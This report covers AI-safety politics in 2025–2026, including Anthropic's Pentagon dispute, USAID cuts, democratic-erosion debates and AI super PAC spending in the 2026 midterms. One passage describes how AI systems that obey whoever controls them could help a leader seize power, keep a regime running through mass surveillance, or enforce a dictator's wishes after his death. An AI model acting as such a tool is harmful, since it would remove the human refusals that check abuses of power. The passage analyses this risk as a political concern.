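Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026 by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation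 under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Anthropic had not endorsed a candidate in this dispute. It had asked for two conditions in a contract, and it had no neutral option, because agreeing to every use of Claude would also have been a decision about autonomous weapons. But the case is not a clean test of neutrality, because the administration may have been reacting to an opponent it already disliked. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, which the White House's advisers supported, and Anthropic has since put money into electoral politics.

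Sacks also attacked advocates, calling them a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said was well funded and included former Biden officials. On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX" and a "SICK conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the investigation into Russian interference. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

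This accusation seems odd given that Trump was answering Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Musk had been the largest donor to Trump's own campaign in 2024, and Altman had met Trump at a Republican convention the week before. If Musk's concern about AI can be called a Democratic plot, an advocacy group can't be sure that staying out of elections will protect it from the same accusation.

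A group can still make the charge of partisanship less believable. Sacks could point to former Biden officials because some do work on AI safety, but he would find it harder to make the charge against an office run by Thune's former campaign aide. The charge also had not persuaded most Republican voters, who still wanted more AI regulation in polls that autumn. When Bannon and LawAI tried to persuade the same senator in 2025, neither had to defend the other's politics. Neutral conduct probably helped safety groups get a hearing from Republicans, though it could not stop a president who wanted an enemy from attacking them.

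### From "hoax" to accord

Trump's position then changed faster than his critics or allies could have planned for. On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal and external reviews. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

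In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Only a month earlier, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

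The reasons for Trump's softer tone are mostly guesswork. The accord came five weeks before the election, so the Democratic victory can't explain it, but fear of losing might. AI had already become a political liability for Trump by mid-September, as ABC News noted. Warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk may also have made it hard for him to keep calling AI risk a Democratic invention, and a voluntary accord let him respond without conceding the need for a law. Both explanations fit the timing, and both may be true. There is less evidence that advocacy groups changed Trump's mind, whether by staying neutral or by taking sides.

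The accord does contain something those groups had wanted. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for their internal controls due a month later. Outside audits were the main thing the June draft offered in exchange for three years of preemption. The companies have now promised these audits without any state giving up a law, but breaking that promise would not be illegal.

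## The second Trump administration: foreign aid cuts and democratic erosion

Within two months of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025, his administration had canceled most programs at the country's main foreign aid agency. The cuts surprised most effective altruists, who had spent over a decade looking for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. A year later, some LessWrong users were asking whether democratic erosion deserved as much of their time as AI. Both developments challenged these communities' habit of staying out of politics, because politics now affected their existing work.

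### The aid cuts

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) managed more than $35 billion in 2024, and its largest areas of spending were humanitarian relief and health. Trump suspended most foreign aid on his first day back in office in 2025 but exempted emergency food and military aid. On March 10, the administration announced that it would cancel 83% of USAID's programs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, led much of the cutting. USAID's offices closed on July 1.

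Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* that the cancellations could remove 88% of support for maternal and child health and 87% of support for tracking epidemics and new diseases. The loss of disease tracking bears directly on existential risk because health officials would rely on the same systems to spot an engineered pandemic. Other countries were unlikely to fill the gap, since Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium had announced cuts of 25% to 40% in their own aid budgets.

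The administration said that USAID had misspent billions and "has little to show since the end of the Cold War", according to Michigan Public's *Study* (2025). James Macinko, one of Cavalcanti's co-authors, responded that the agency had cost the average taxpayer about 18 cents a day and saved tens of millions of lives. An agency can waste a lot of money and still save many lives. Ozy Brennan's *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025), which strongly opposes the cuts, concedes that much of USAID's spending did less good than handing out the cash would have.

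### How many deaths?

Cavalcanti and colleagues produced the most widely quoted forecast. They studied 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021 and grouped the data by how much USAID spent per person each year. They compared each country mainly with itself in other years, so lasting differences such as climate shouldn't distort the result. They also adjusted for income, sanitation, the number of doctors and similar factors. Spending of $7.10 or more per person was associated with a death rate 15% lower than spending below $1.97. For children under five, the death rate was 32% lower.

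From this they calculated that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths in 21 years. They then compared a future in which funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and to nothing from 2026. They projected that ending the funding would cause 14 million more deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million among young children. The forecast assumes that USAID's work stops completely, so fewer people will die if the State Department keeps an HIV program running or an African government takes one over.

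The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million* reports that Brown, a New York University professor, called the estimate of past deaths prevented "patently absurd" because it exceeds the entire fall in world mortality over the period by 13 million lives. The smaller fall in mortality doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate, because USAID was already at work in 2001. A program that prevents a million deaths every year for 21 years prevents 21 million in total, but the death rate need not fall if the program was already preventing those deaths in the first year. Still, the estimate implies that a single agency prevented 7% of all deaths in these countries, during two decades when their average income more than doubled.

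*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* (2025) describes a LessWrong user's attempt at a simpler version of the study's analysis. Using 129 countries and none of the original adjustments, the user found that high spending was associated with a death rate about 13.5% lower, close to the published 15%. But the link was no longer statistically significant when the user sorted countries into spending groups separately for each year, or switched to another standard model for death counts. The user suspected p-hacking, or trying different methods until one gives an impressive result.

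A commenter replied that dropping all 14 adjustments makes the test much weaker, so mixed results were likely even if the original study was right. The user answered that adjustments can mislead too, since a country's health spending, for example, might depend on how much aid it gets. Cavalcanti and colleagues say they also tried the other model and their findings held up, but they had not published their code or processed data, so the user could not check this.

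The main model also doesn't adjust for money from other donors, such as Britain or the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A country that received a lot from USAID in a given year may have received a lot from these donors as well, so the estimate of lives saved by USAID may include lives that others helped to save.

Estimates that use different methods are also large. An earlier one, which added up USAID's work on HIV, malaria, vaccines and other problems, was that the agency saved about 3.3 million lives a year. *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* (Collins, 2026) reports a forecast of that many deaths from cuts by all donors, based on 93 countries. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* puts the same forecast at 9.4 million deaths if the cuts are a milder 11% a year. In *BU researcher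 warns of 367,000 deaths from halted USAID programs*, Brooke Nichols estimates that 332,553 people had already died from the cuts by June 26, 2025. Her figure covers programs that made up 42% of USAID's former budget, but it also comes from a model. Nobody has counted these deaths, and many poor countries don't record causes of death reliably.

The political argument doesn't depend on the 14 million figure being right. If that estimate is ten times too high, the cuts will still kill 1.4 million people by 2030. At $5,000 per life, the $418 million that GiveWell committed in 2025 would save about 84,000 people.

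### The cost of not talking about politics

In August 2025, an EA Forum post called *Politics is an EA blindspot* used the cuts as its main example of what the movement had missed. It said they were probably the biggest event in global health that decade and a total surprise to most effective altruists. It also said individual politicians were likely to be the most important people in AI governance, yet the community barely discussed them in public.

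The author worried most that people draw conclusions from silence. Effective altruists often defer to senior members of the movement, and if those members never mention an election, others assume it can't matter much. A newcomer who reads the forum will either assume the same or decide that the movement is missing something obvious. The senior members may be very worried but careful about what they publish.

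Silence also prevents people from learning. An analyst who works out how a new administration might treat foreign aid has few places to publish and few willing funders, partly because charities avoid anything that looks like campaigning. The next analyst then has to repeat the analysis. One of the essay's complaints was that some people were still treating the US government as roughly the Biden administration with some Republican features.

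The essay accepted most of the case against partisanship. Taking sides can antagonize officials, cost an organization its funding and divide the movement, and the essay concluded that most members should stay nonpartisan. It proposed that a few people write openly about named politicians without claiming to speak for effective altruism, and that organizations commission political research even if they keep it private. Conference organizers could also explain that they discourage partisan talk because of the risks, so that nobody takes the silence to mean that politics is unimportant.

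A more ambitious proposal was to replace nonpartisanship with bipartisanship. Corporations and the crypto industry have both committed Republicans and Democrats working for them, who can speak to their own parties as insiders. The author admitted not knowing how a community with so few conservatives could do this. One commenter suggested that if 80% of members supported one party, the other 20% should post four times as often, which would be a heavy burden on the few Republicans willing to post.

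The more modest proposals are easier to defend. A global health charity can forecast what a new president might cut without saying how its staff voted, and in late 2024 such a forecast would have been useful to people whether or not they welcomed the election result.

### Could anyone have prevented the cuts?

Commenters soon asked whether better analysis would have changed anything. One pointed out that the essay argued that politics is important, but not that it is neglected or tractable. Another replied that these criteria are for choosing between causes, while the essay was about understanding the conditions in which every cause operates. That is a fair defense of more research, but anyone who wants to move money into elections still has to show that spending there is important, neglected and tractable.

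In about September 2024, after an hour or two of research, one commenter estimated that a victory for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, would mean about $16 billion more in foreign aid over four years. The estimate assumed that Harris would spend as much as Joe Biden had and that Trump would return to the levels of his first term. The commenter correctly predicted a drop in aid under Trump but did not anticipate that his administration would close USAID.

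A donation to Harris's campaign would have changed her odds of winning only slightly, so its expected value was a small fraction of the $16 billion in aid at stake. For the expected gain in aid to match a $10 million donation, the money would have had to raise her chance of winning by one in 1,600. If the loss of aid turned out to be five times as large, one in 8,000 would have been enough. Her campaign raised more than $1 billion, so another $10 million would have added less than 1%. The required increase in her chance of winning is larger if a dollar given to GiveWell's best charities does more good than the average dollar of government aid.

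A commenter who had helped research this question thought that donations were probably competitive with many top giving opportunities, and that an effort in 2023 to persuade Biden not to run might have achieved more. Others were doubtful because Moskovitz was already among the ten biggest donors of the 2024 elections and Harris still lost. One skeptic thought that even the movement's full effort would not have been enough, and that trying would have antagonized Trump.

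Lobbying Congress might not have worked either. Brennan notes that USAID had been an uncontroversial, bipartisan program for sixty years, and blames its end on Musk's personal views. A senator who supported foreign aid could do little unless she was willing to fight hard for it. Cross-party support had protected the ozone treaty for decades, but it offers less protection against a president who acts without Congress. One commenter wondered whether being friends with Musk would have been more useful than political action.

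Contingency planning was probably the most practical option. Aid organizations were overwhelmed when the cuts came. With a few months' preparation, donors might have kept more clinics open, for example by deciding in advance which parts of PEPFAR, the American program against HIV, to rescue first. Such a plan would have cost little and would not have required endorsing a candidate.

### Is American democracy eroding?

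Brennan considers the state of American democracy the main reason to oppose Trump. After losing the 2020 election, Trump tried to overturn the result, and in 2025 he pardoned the people who had stormed the Capitol to keep him in power. Since then, Brennan writes, he has given traditionally independent posts to loyalists, prosecuted people who investigated him, withheld money that Congress had allocated and deployed California's National Guard against the governor's wishes. In December 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that the United States would stop being a democracy by 2030, though few people had made predictions.

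One of Brennan's readers saw much of the same conduct as good for democracy. The reader argued that voters elect the president, that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, and that an official whom the president can't fire is accountable to nobody. The reader also thought Democrats had started the abuse of prosecutions by charging Trump over hush money, and that Biden had also broken the law when he canceled student debt.

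The two sides therefore agree on many of the facts and disagree about what democracy requires. A president who fires civil servants may be strengthening democracy if it mainly means that voters control the government, but weakens it if it also requires courts, inspectors and other checks that can stop an elected leader. The reader's theory works only while voters can remove the president, so the attempt to overturn the 2020 election is the hardest fact for it to explain. The reader, too, called it an attempted coup, but thought Trump's fight against the bureaucracy might do more good in the long run.

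Brennan wrote that Trump had openly defied as many as one in three court orders against him, and the reader replied that similar claims had not held up. A LessWrong user argued that presidents usually get around a ruling instead of defying it, by trying another legal justification for the same policy, as Biden's administration did with student debt.

The November 2026 midterms provide some reassurance that the opposition can still campaign and win. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* reported. The election can't show whether the administration will obey the new Congress, which will take office in January 2027.

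### The LessWrong posts of January 2026

On January 11, 2026, Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, called for strong opposition leaders who could win Republican support. Raemon ranked the problem among the top seven things to consider working on that year, and possibly the top four. Raemon thought the administration was moving too quickly for opponents to organize a response, and wanted them to focus on protecting the Constitution and set aside the usual liberal agenda, because they could not succeed without Republicans.

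Even so, Raemon was not working on it, because there was no obvious way to help, learning how would take a long time, and AI was far more neglected. About half the country already thought Trump was out of control, but very few people understood what AI was about to do.

Two weeks later, Raemon and a co-author, Elizabeth, proposed a way to check whether they were overreacting. In *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach"* (2026), they planned to have about 250 AI agents search every year of American history for incidents. The agents would record, for example, how often each president had ignored a court order or sent troops abroad without Congress's approval. They would also look at pardons and how much richer each president became in office. Other AI systems would remove duplicates and check each incident against its source. Raemon and Elizabeth asked readers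 to suggest better measures before they ran the search, so that Trump's supporters might accept the results.

Readers found serious problems with the measures, which came from accusations against Trump and so could miss worse conduct of other kinds. One commenter compared this to calling Bill Clinton the most corrupt president because he lied under oath, while overlooking the 1920s Teapot Dome scandal, in which a cabinet member took bribes to lease out the government's oil. Old newspapers and modern websites don't cover presidents equally thoroughly. Several people thought AI models were biased against Trump. One proposed swapping his name for Biden's in recent news stories to see whether the models rated the same act differently.

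The full comparison seems never to have appeared. Raemon's LessWrong posts up to mid-August 2026 include no results. The morning after the proposal, Raemon agreed that it would not work as a way to engage Trump's supporters, and later considered comparing countries instead. But the authors did check one suggestion, that investors were pulling money out of the United States. Elizabeth found the evidence more favorable to Trump than expected and became slightly less worried about the economy. This small change of mind came from asking strangers for evidence, and an argument among friends probably would not have produced it.

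Some readers objected to having the discussion at all. One protested that LessWrong was a "marvelously politics-free space" and that people could discuss Trump almost anywhere else. After a few replies, this reader called the protest an overreaction but still worried about an outbreak of political anger. Another critic argued more firmly that if people may break a norm whenever an opponent is bad enough, they have an incentive to work themselves into a frenzy, because the angriest side gets the most freedom. This critic concluded that the norm should hold however bad Trump is.

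That argument has some force, since nearly everyone in a heated dispute believes the emergency is real. But a rule without exceptions would also stop a community from discussing a real emergency. One opponent of the rule asked whether it would still apply if Satan were president and killing a million people a day. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay doesn't support a complete ban either, because it warns against needless political examples.

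Other readers asked why the recent posts took it for granted that Trump was dangerous. Raemon answered that the discussion had long been going on in person and in private chat groups, so those involved had stopped explaining their assumptions. Raemon added that these private circles were more one-sided than LessWrong. A taboo on public political talk can therefore make a community's political views worse, because people keep forming them in private, where fewer opponents can object.

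In December 2025, Raemon's *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* called for a political bloc that would work on AI and on keeping government from decaying, without ruining the community's intellectual standards. Raemon later explained that private networks of this kind already existed. Organizers had circulated documents, messaged thousands of people directly, and persuaded hundreds to donate to candidates.

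According to one organizer, the Centre for Effective Altruism refused to host talks on democracy at its 2026 conference in San Francisco, citing the rules for charities. Those rules ban campaigning for candidates but allow talks about democracy, and the organizer suspected that the Centre feared the administration. The organizer and some colleagues held a well-attended unofficial event on the subject instead.

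### Why erosion might be an existential risk

Dictatorships usually end, so the loss of American democracy, however terrible, would not normally count as an existential risk. Some people think AI could change this by making rulers less dependent on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament. Refusals matter in smaller ways too. In February 2025, Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned rather than drop a corruption case against New York's mayor. Her superiors found others to do it, but her resignation showed the public that something was wrong.

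An AI system might not refuse. If such systems did most of the work of soldiers, prosecutors and intelligence analysts, and obeyed whoever controlled them, a president who wanted to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate. AI could also help a regime last. With enough of it, a government could read everyone's messages, which a secret police force can't do, and it might instruct its systems to keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

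If this is right, erosion is dangerous long before a coup because it removes people who might notice or resist one. In one night in January 2025, for example, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal agencies. A federal court later ruled the firings illegal. AI researchers may also stop reporting problems if an administration punishes critics.

The argument is strongest if transformative AI arrives before Trump leaves office. The rules for it would then come from an administration that, in Brennan's view, has little interest in expert advice and listens to Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who dismisses AI risk. Brennan thinks human-level AI will come either by about 2032 or several decades later, and finds even a 5% chance of it by 2030 frightening.

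People who thought the next president might be in office when superhuman AI arrived could still disagree about whom to support. Before the 2024 election, the policy analyst Sam Hammond used this premise to argue for Trump, as *Three months in evaluating three rationalist cases for Trump* recounts. He feared that interest groups would dominate a Democratic administration, and pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the fast and successful effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines under Trump. He was convinced that the election mattered, but this did not help him predict how the winner would govern.

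Some protections don't require choosing a party. Congress could require military AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, which would appeal to conservatives who fear the next Democratic president as well as liberals who fear Trump. This would be a sideways reform in Hanson's sense, though the administration might still treat it as an attack, as its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests.

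### Bias, skill and a crowded field

A community that leans left will find it easy to believe that a Republican president threatens democracy, so it has reason to distrust its own judgment. Conservative commenters on both forums objected that members got their news from outlets hostile to Trump and never saw the other side's complaints. One LessWrong user listed acts that would turn many of Trump's supporters against him, such as openly defying the Supreme Court, and doubted that Trump's critics could name anything that would change their minds. Trying to name such evidence is a useful test, and anyone who wants to spend a year on democratic erosion could first write down what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

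The movement's political skill is also in doubt. An EA Forum commenter saw little evidence of it and cited the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in 2023. Most effective altruists have technical backgrounds, and the commenter thought they should find and help people with better political instincts. Someone else replied that campaigns also need people who will tell them unwelcome truths about their polling. Flynn's defeat gives these doubts some support, since his backers overlooked how few local donors he had.

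Defending democracy is also a crowded field. Lawyers, unions, newspapers and the Democratic Party were already fighting the administration, and most of them had more money and experience than the AI safety movement. One reply was that the field has no equivalent of GiveWell to show donors which groups get the best results. Long-term causes of democratic erosion, such as closed party primaries, may also get less attention than each day's crisis. These gaps suggest that a few specialists could contribute something, but they give an AI researcher little reason to change jobs.

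### Brennan's case for donating

In December 2025, Brennan proposed that American effective altruists who had no plans to change jobs give directly to candidates before the end of the year. Brennan recommended Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California to those who cared most about AI safety. For everyone else, Brennan recommended mostly moderate Democrats in competitive districts, in order to win Republican seats even if progressive donors disliked some of the candidates' views.

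Candidates pay less for advertisements than outside groups do, and they can plan their campaigns around their own polling. Early money also helps them look like front-runners, which attracts endorsements and more donations. In the last six weeks before an election, campaigns often struggle to spend extra money well.

Brennan's most original argument was that the legal limit on donations prevents large donors from funding the best political opportunities before small donors reach them, which a large foundation can do in most areas of effective altruism. Nobody may give a federal candidate more than $7,000 across the primary and general elections, so Moskovitz can give no more than any other well-off supporter. Giving the maximum to everyone on the main list would cost about $64,000. Even with the limit, political money isn't scarce, because campaigns in close races have many thousands of other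 donors and super PACs can spend as much as they like.

A reader who found the case for electing Democrats convincing pointed out that Brennan had never compared these donations with funding for malaria nets or AI safety research. Brennan had admitted that nobody knows what it costs to change a vote.

By a rough calculation, a $7,000 gift to a House campaign does more good than the same gift to malaria nets only if control of the House is worth more than about 800,000 lives. Suppose the campaign has $10 million, and doubling its budget would raise the candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points. The gift would then raise that chance by about one in 29,000. If there is a one in 20 chance that this seat decides who controls the House, the gift has about one chance in 570,000 of changing control. Spent on malaria nets at $5,000 per life, the same $7,000 would save 1.4 lives.

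Cavalcanti and colleagues expect the end of USAID to cause nearly five million deaths in 2027 and 2028, so a Democratic House would have to prevent about one in six of them to save 800,000 lives. It could demand more aid in budget negotiations, but the administration has already declined to spend money that Congress approved. A donor who also counts benefits to democracy or AI policy might easily reach the equivalent of 800,000 lives. But these inputs are guesses, and a seat rarely has as much as a one-in-20 chance of deciding control of the House. If the chance were one in 200, control would have to be worth eight million lives.

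Brennan advised some people not to donate, because political donations are public and a record of supporting Democrats can disqualify someone from certain government jobs. Brennan wrote that anyone willing and able to work in the Trump administration should probably do so, as long as the job doesn't involve helping to undermine democracy. Brennan believed that officials and advisers had restrained Trump in his first term, and that people inside the government were still protecting parts of foreign aid and making AI policy a little saner.

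## AI money in the 2026 elections

Brennan's advice was for individuals, who may give a federal candidate only $7,000. Super PACs have no such limit, and before the November 2026 midterms the AI industry and its critics each built a network of them. This was the movement's largest test so far of whether it can get the laws it wants through electoral work.

### The argument for replacing politicians

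The case for entering elections can start from Yudkowsky's (2026) claim, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that only governments acting together can stop companies from building an AI far smarter than humans. Such an AI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a ban has to hold everywhere. If one company closed, its rivals would hire the researchers and buy the chips. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly, whereas closing a single coal plant does leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air. He wants a treaty that keeps the specialized chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centers under international supervision, and governments would enforce it by military force if diplomacy failed.

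Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, asked how anyone expected to get such a treaty without a political movement behind it. Kuperman thought many LessWrong users were waiting for politicians to come around by themselves, perhaps after a frightening display of what AI can do. He gave three examples of how slowly Congress acts when its members' seats are safe:

- Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law.
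- More Americans have favored ending the Cuban embargo than keeping it since 1999, but it remains in place.
- Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't get full authority over it until 2016 and didn't ban the chrysotile form until 2024.

Kuperman expected AI to be even harder. Experts disagree about the danger, politicians are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, and the industry will spend heavily on elections whether or not its critics do.

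The examples show that popular support isn't enough to change policy, but they don't all show that elections are the remedy. Cuba fits Kuperman's argument best. Many Cuban Americans in Florida chose candidates based on the embargo, while most people who opposed it cared more about other issues, so politicians listened to the smaller group. Asbestos fits less well, because the EPA got its new authority from a chemicals law that passed the House 403–12 after long negotiations involving both parties, the industry and environmental groups. The process was very slow, but no legislator had to lose a seat for the law to pass.

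One commenter wondered whom Kuperman was arguing against, since people in the movement were already donating to candidates and lobbying. Another objected to the presidential campaign for Dustin Moskovitz that Kuperman promoted at the end of the essay. The commenter argued that persuasion would be more promising if it had a 10% chance of getting an ordinary president to accept a treaty, while a campaign had a 1% chance of electing a president who already wanted one. Kuperman answered that the plans are compatible, and that politicians won't be persuaded until they see that voters care. That may be true, but both plans would need money and staff from the same small movement.

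Yudkowsky writes in his essay that when supporters of a national ban on new data centers asked his opinion, he told them an AI in another country would be just as dangerous. They later added limits on chip exports, and he thinks his comment may have helped. Improving a proposal through persuasion is much easier than finding 60 senators who will vote for it.

### Leading the Future and Public First

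The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors: the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

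Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake built up a huge fund for the 2024 elections, then used it to punish critics and reward friends in both parties. A fund like this can influence legislators who never face an attack ad, because they know one is possible.

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger AI safeguards, and Sludge (2026) reports that its side would let states enforce their own stricter rules. It too has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy (Democratic) and Defending Our Values (Republican). Its nonprofit, Public First Action, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, 2026).

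Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that Anthropic was still the only publicly named donor in April, because such groups don't have to identify their donors. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but receiving $20 million for other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First network.

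Leading the Future hasn't been fully open about its money either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, reports that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Some safety donors had a more modest aim than Kuperman's. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. He feared that politicians would stop talking about AI if a rich opponent was ready to attack them. He gave to both Democrats and Republicans. Safety donors can achieve this aim by convincing legislators that they will have help if the industry attacks them, even if the donors don't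 win most races.

### Alex Bores in New York

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state law on safety plans for the most advanced AI models. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so whoever won the primary would effectively win the seat.

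Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member and former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler.

Leading the Future had stopped the candidate it opposed, but it hadn't gained an ally. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that on the night of his victory, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

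Bores may be right about the attention, but it's an expensive way to get it. Both leading candidates wanted AI rules, so safety donors lost less than they would have if an opponent of regulation had won, and they had less to gain from a Bores victory than one might infer from the $15 million. Bores's supporters could reply that Congress has plenty of sympathetic members but hardly any who have written an AI safety law.

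The result also does not show that the industry's ads beat Bores, since his AI backers outspent the industry's network by nearly two to one. Like Carrick Flynn in 2022, Bores finished second and had to answer for his donors, even though he had the local record that Flynn lacked. Lasher's remark treated safety money as one company's money. Molly White, an independent researcher, made a similar point before the vote in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), saying that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

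A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill could take the race as a warning, because the industry may spend $8 million against her, or as encouragement, because safety donors may spend $15 million to support her.

### What a donation can cost the donor

People who gave directly to Bores took a personal risk. Campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200, and anybody can search the records. Brennan had warned that a history of donating to Democrats could rule someone out of certain government jobs. Effective altruists who promoted Bores in October 2025 told readers to consider their careers before donating.

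The risk can come from the donor's own party too. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat before she had said whether she would retire. A policy analyst who donated to him that week would have been on record as backing a challenger to one of the most powerful Democrats in the country. One supporter who gave Wiener the full $7,000 suggested that people in federal policy consider waiting for Pelosi to decide.

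Donors may also attract unexpected publicity. Curi's article named a researcher at OpenAI and another at Redwood, an AI safety organization, among the donors. On the other side, Greg Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

A political donation would probably do almost no harm to the career of a software engineer who never wants a government job, but it could do a lot of harm to that of a researcher with a good chance of joining a federal office that tests AI models. If she gave $7,000, it would be less than one two-thousandth of what Public First spent on Bores, though a campaign can use direct gifts more efficiently than outside money. If she lost the job because of the donation, she would lose years of influence over how the government evaluates AI. She could instead give to a nonprofit that keeps its donors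 private, but she would have less say over which candidates benefited.

### How much did AI groups spend?

Published totals range from $48 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the largest total, which combines spending by crypto and AI super PACs. Crypto accounts for $170 million of that, leaving about $80 million for AI. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, separately lists $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, the figure Sataua uses.

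Sledge counts only the two main networks and only the primaries. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found over $29 million from groups that favor the industry and $21 million from skeptical ones. But his count seems to leave out candidates who had already lost, because he names only two who had received more than $1 million in support from skeptics, and Bores isn't one of them. The New York race would account for most of the gap between his total and $79 million.

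| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Crypto and AI super PACs, whole cycle |
| $79 million | Sataua | AI super PACs, whole cycle |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| About $50 million | Rouhandeh | Groups for and against the industry, apparently without defeated primary candidates |
| $48 million | Curi | AI safety groups and individual donors, up to mid-October |

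Figures for the New York race differ for similar reasons. Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, while Fortune's $27 million appears to include spending by other safety super PACs.

On any of these counts, the safety side spent about as much on elections as the industry did, and perhaps more. Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), but it grew cautious as voters turned against data centers. By October 26, it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in its accounts.

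### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. They also won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

Safety advocates celebrated the results, which Public First called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) said on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that voters in both red and blue states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. Public First's record looks weaker in the closest races. The table combines Sataua's figures with those from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

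| Race | Leading the Future | Safety groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Most of $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
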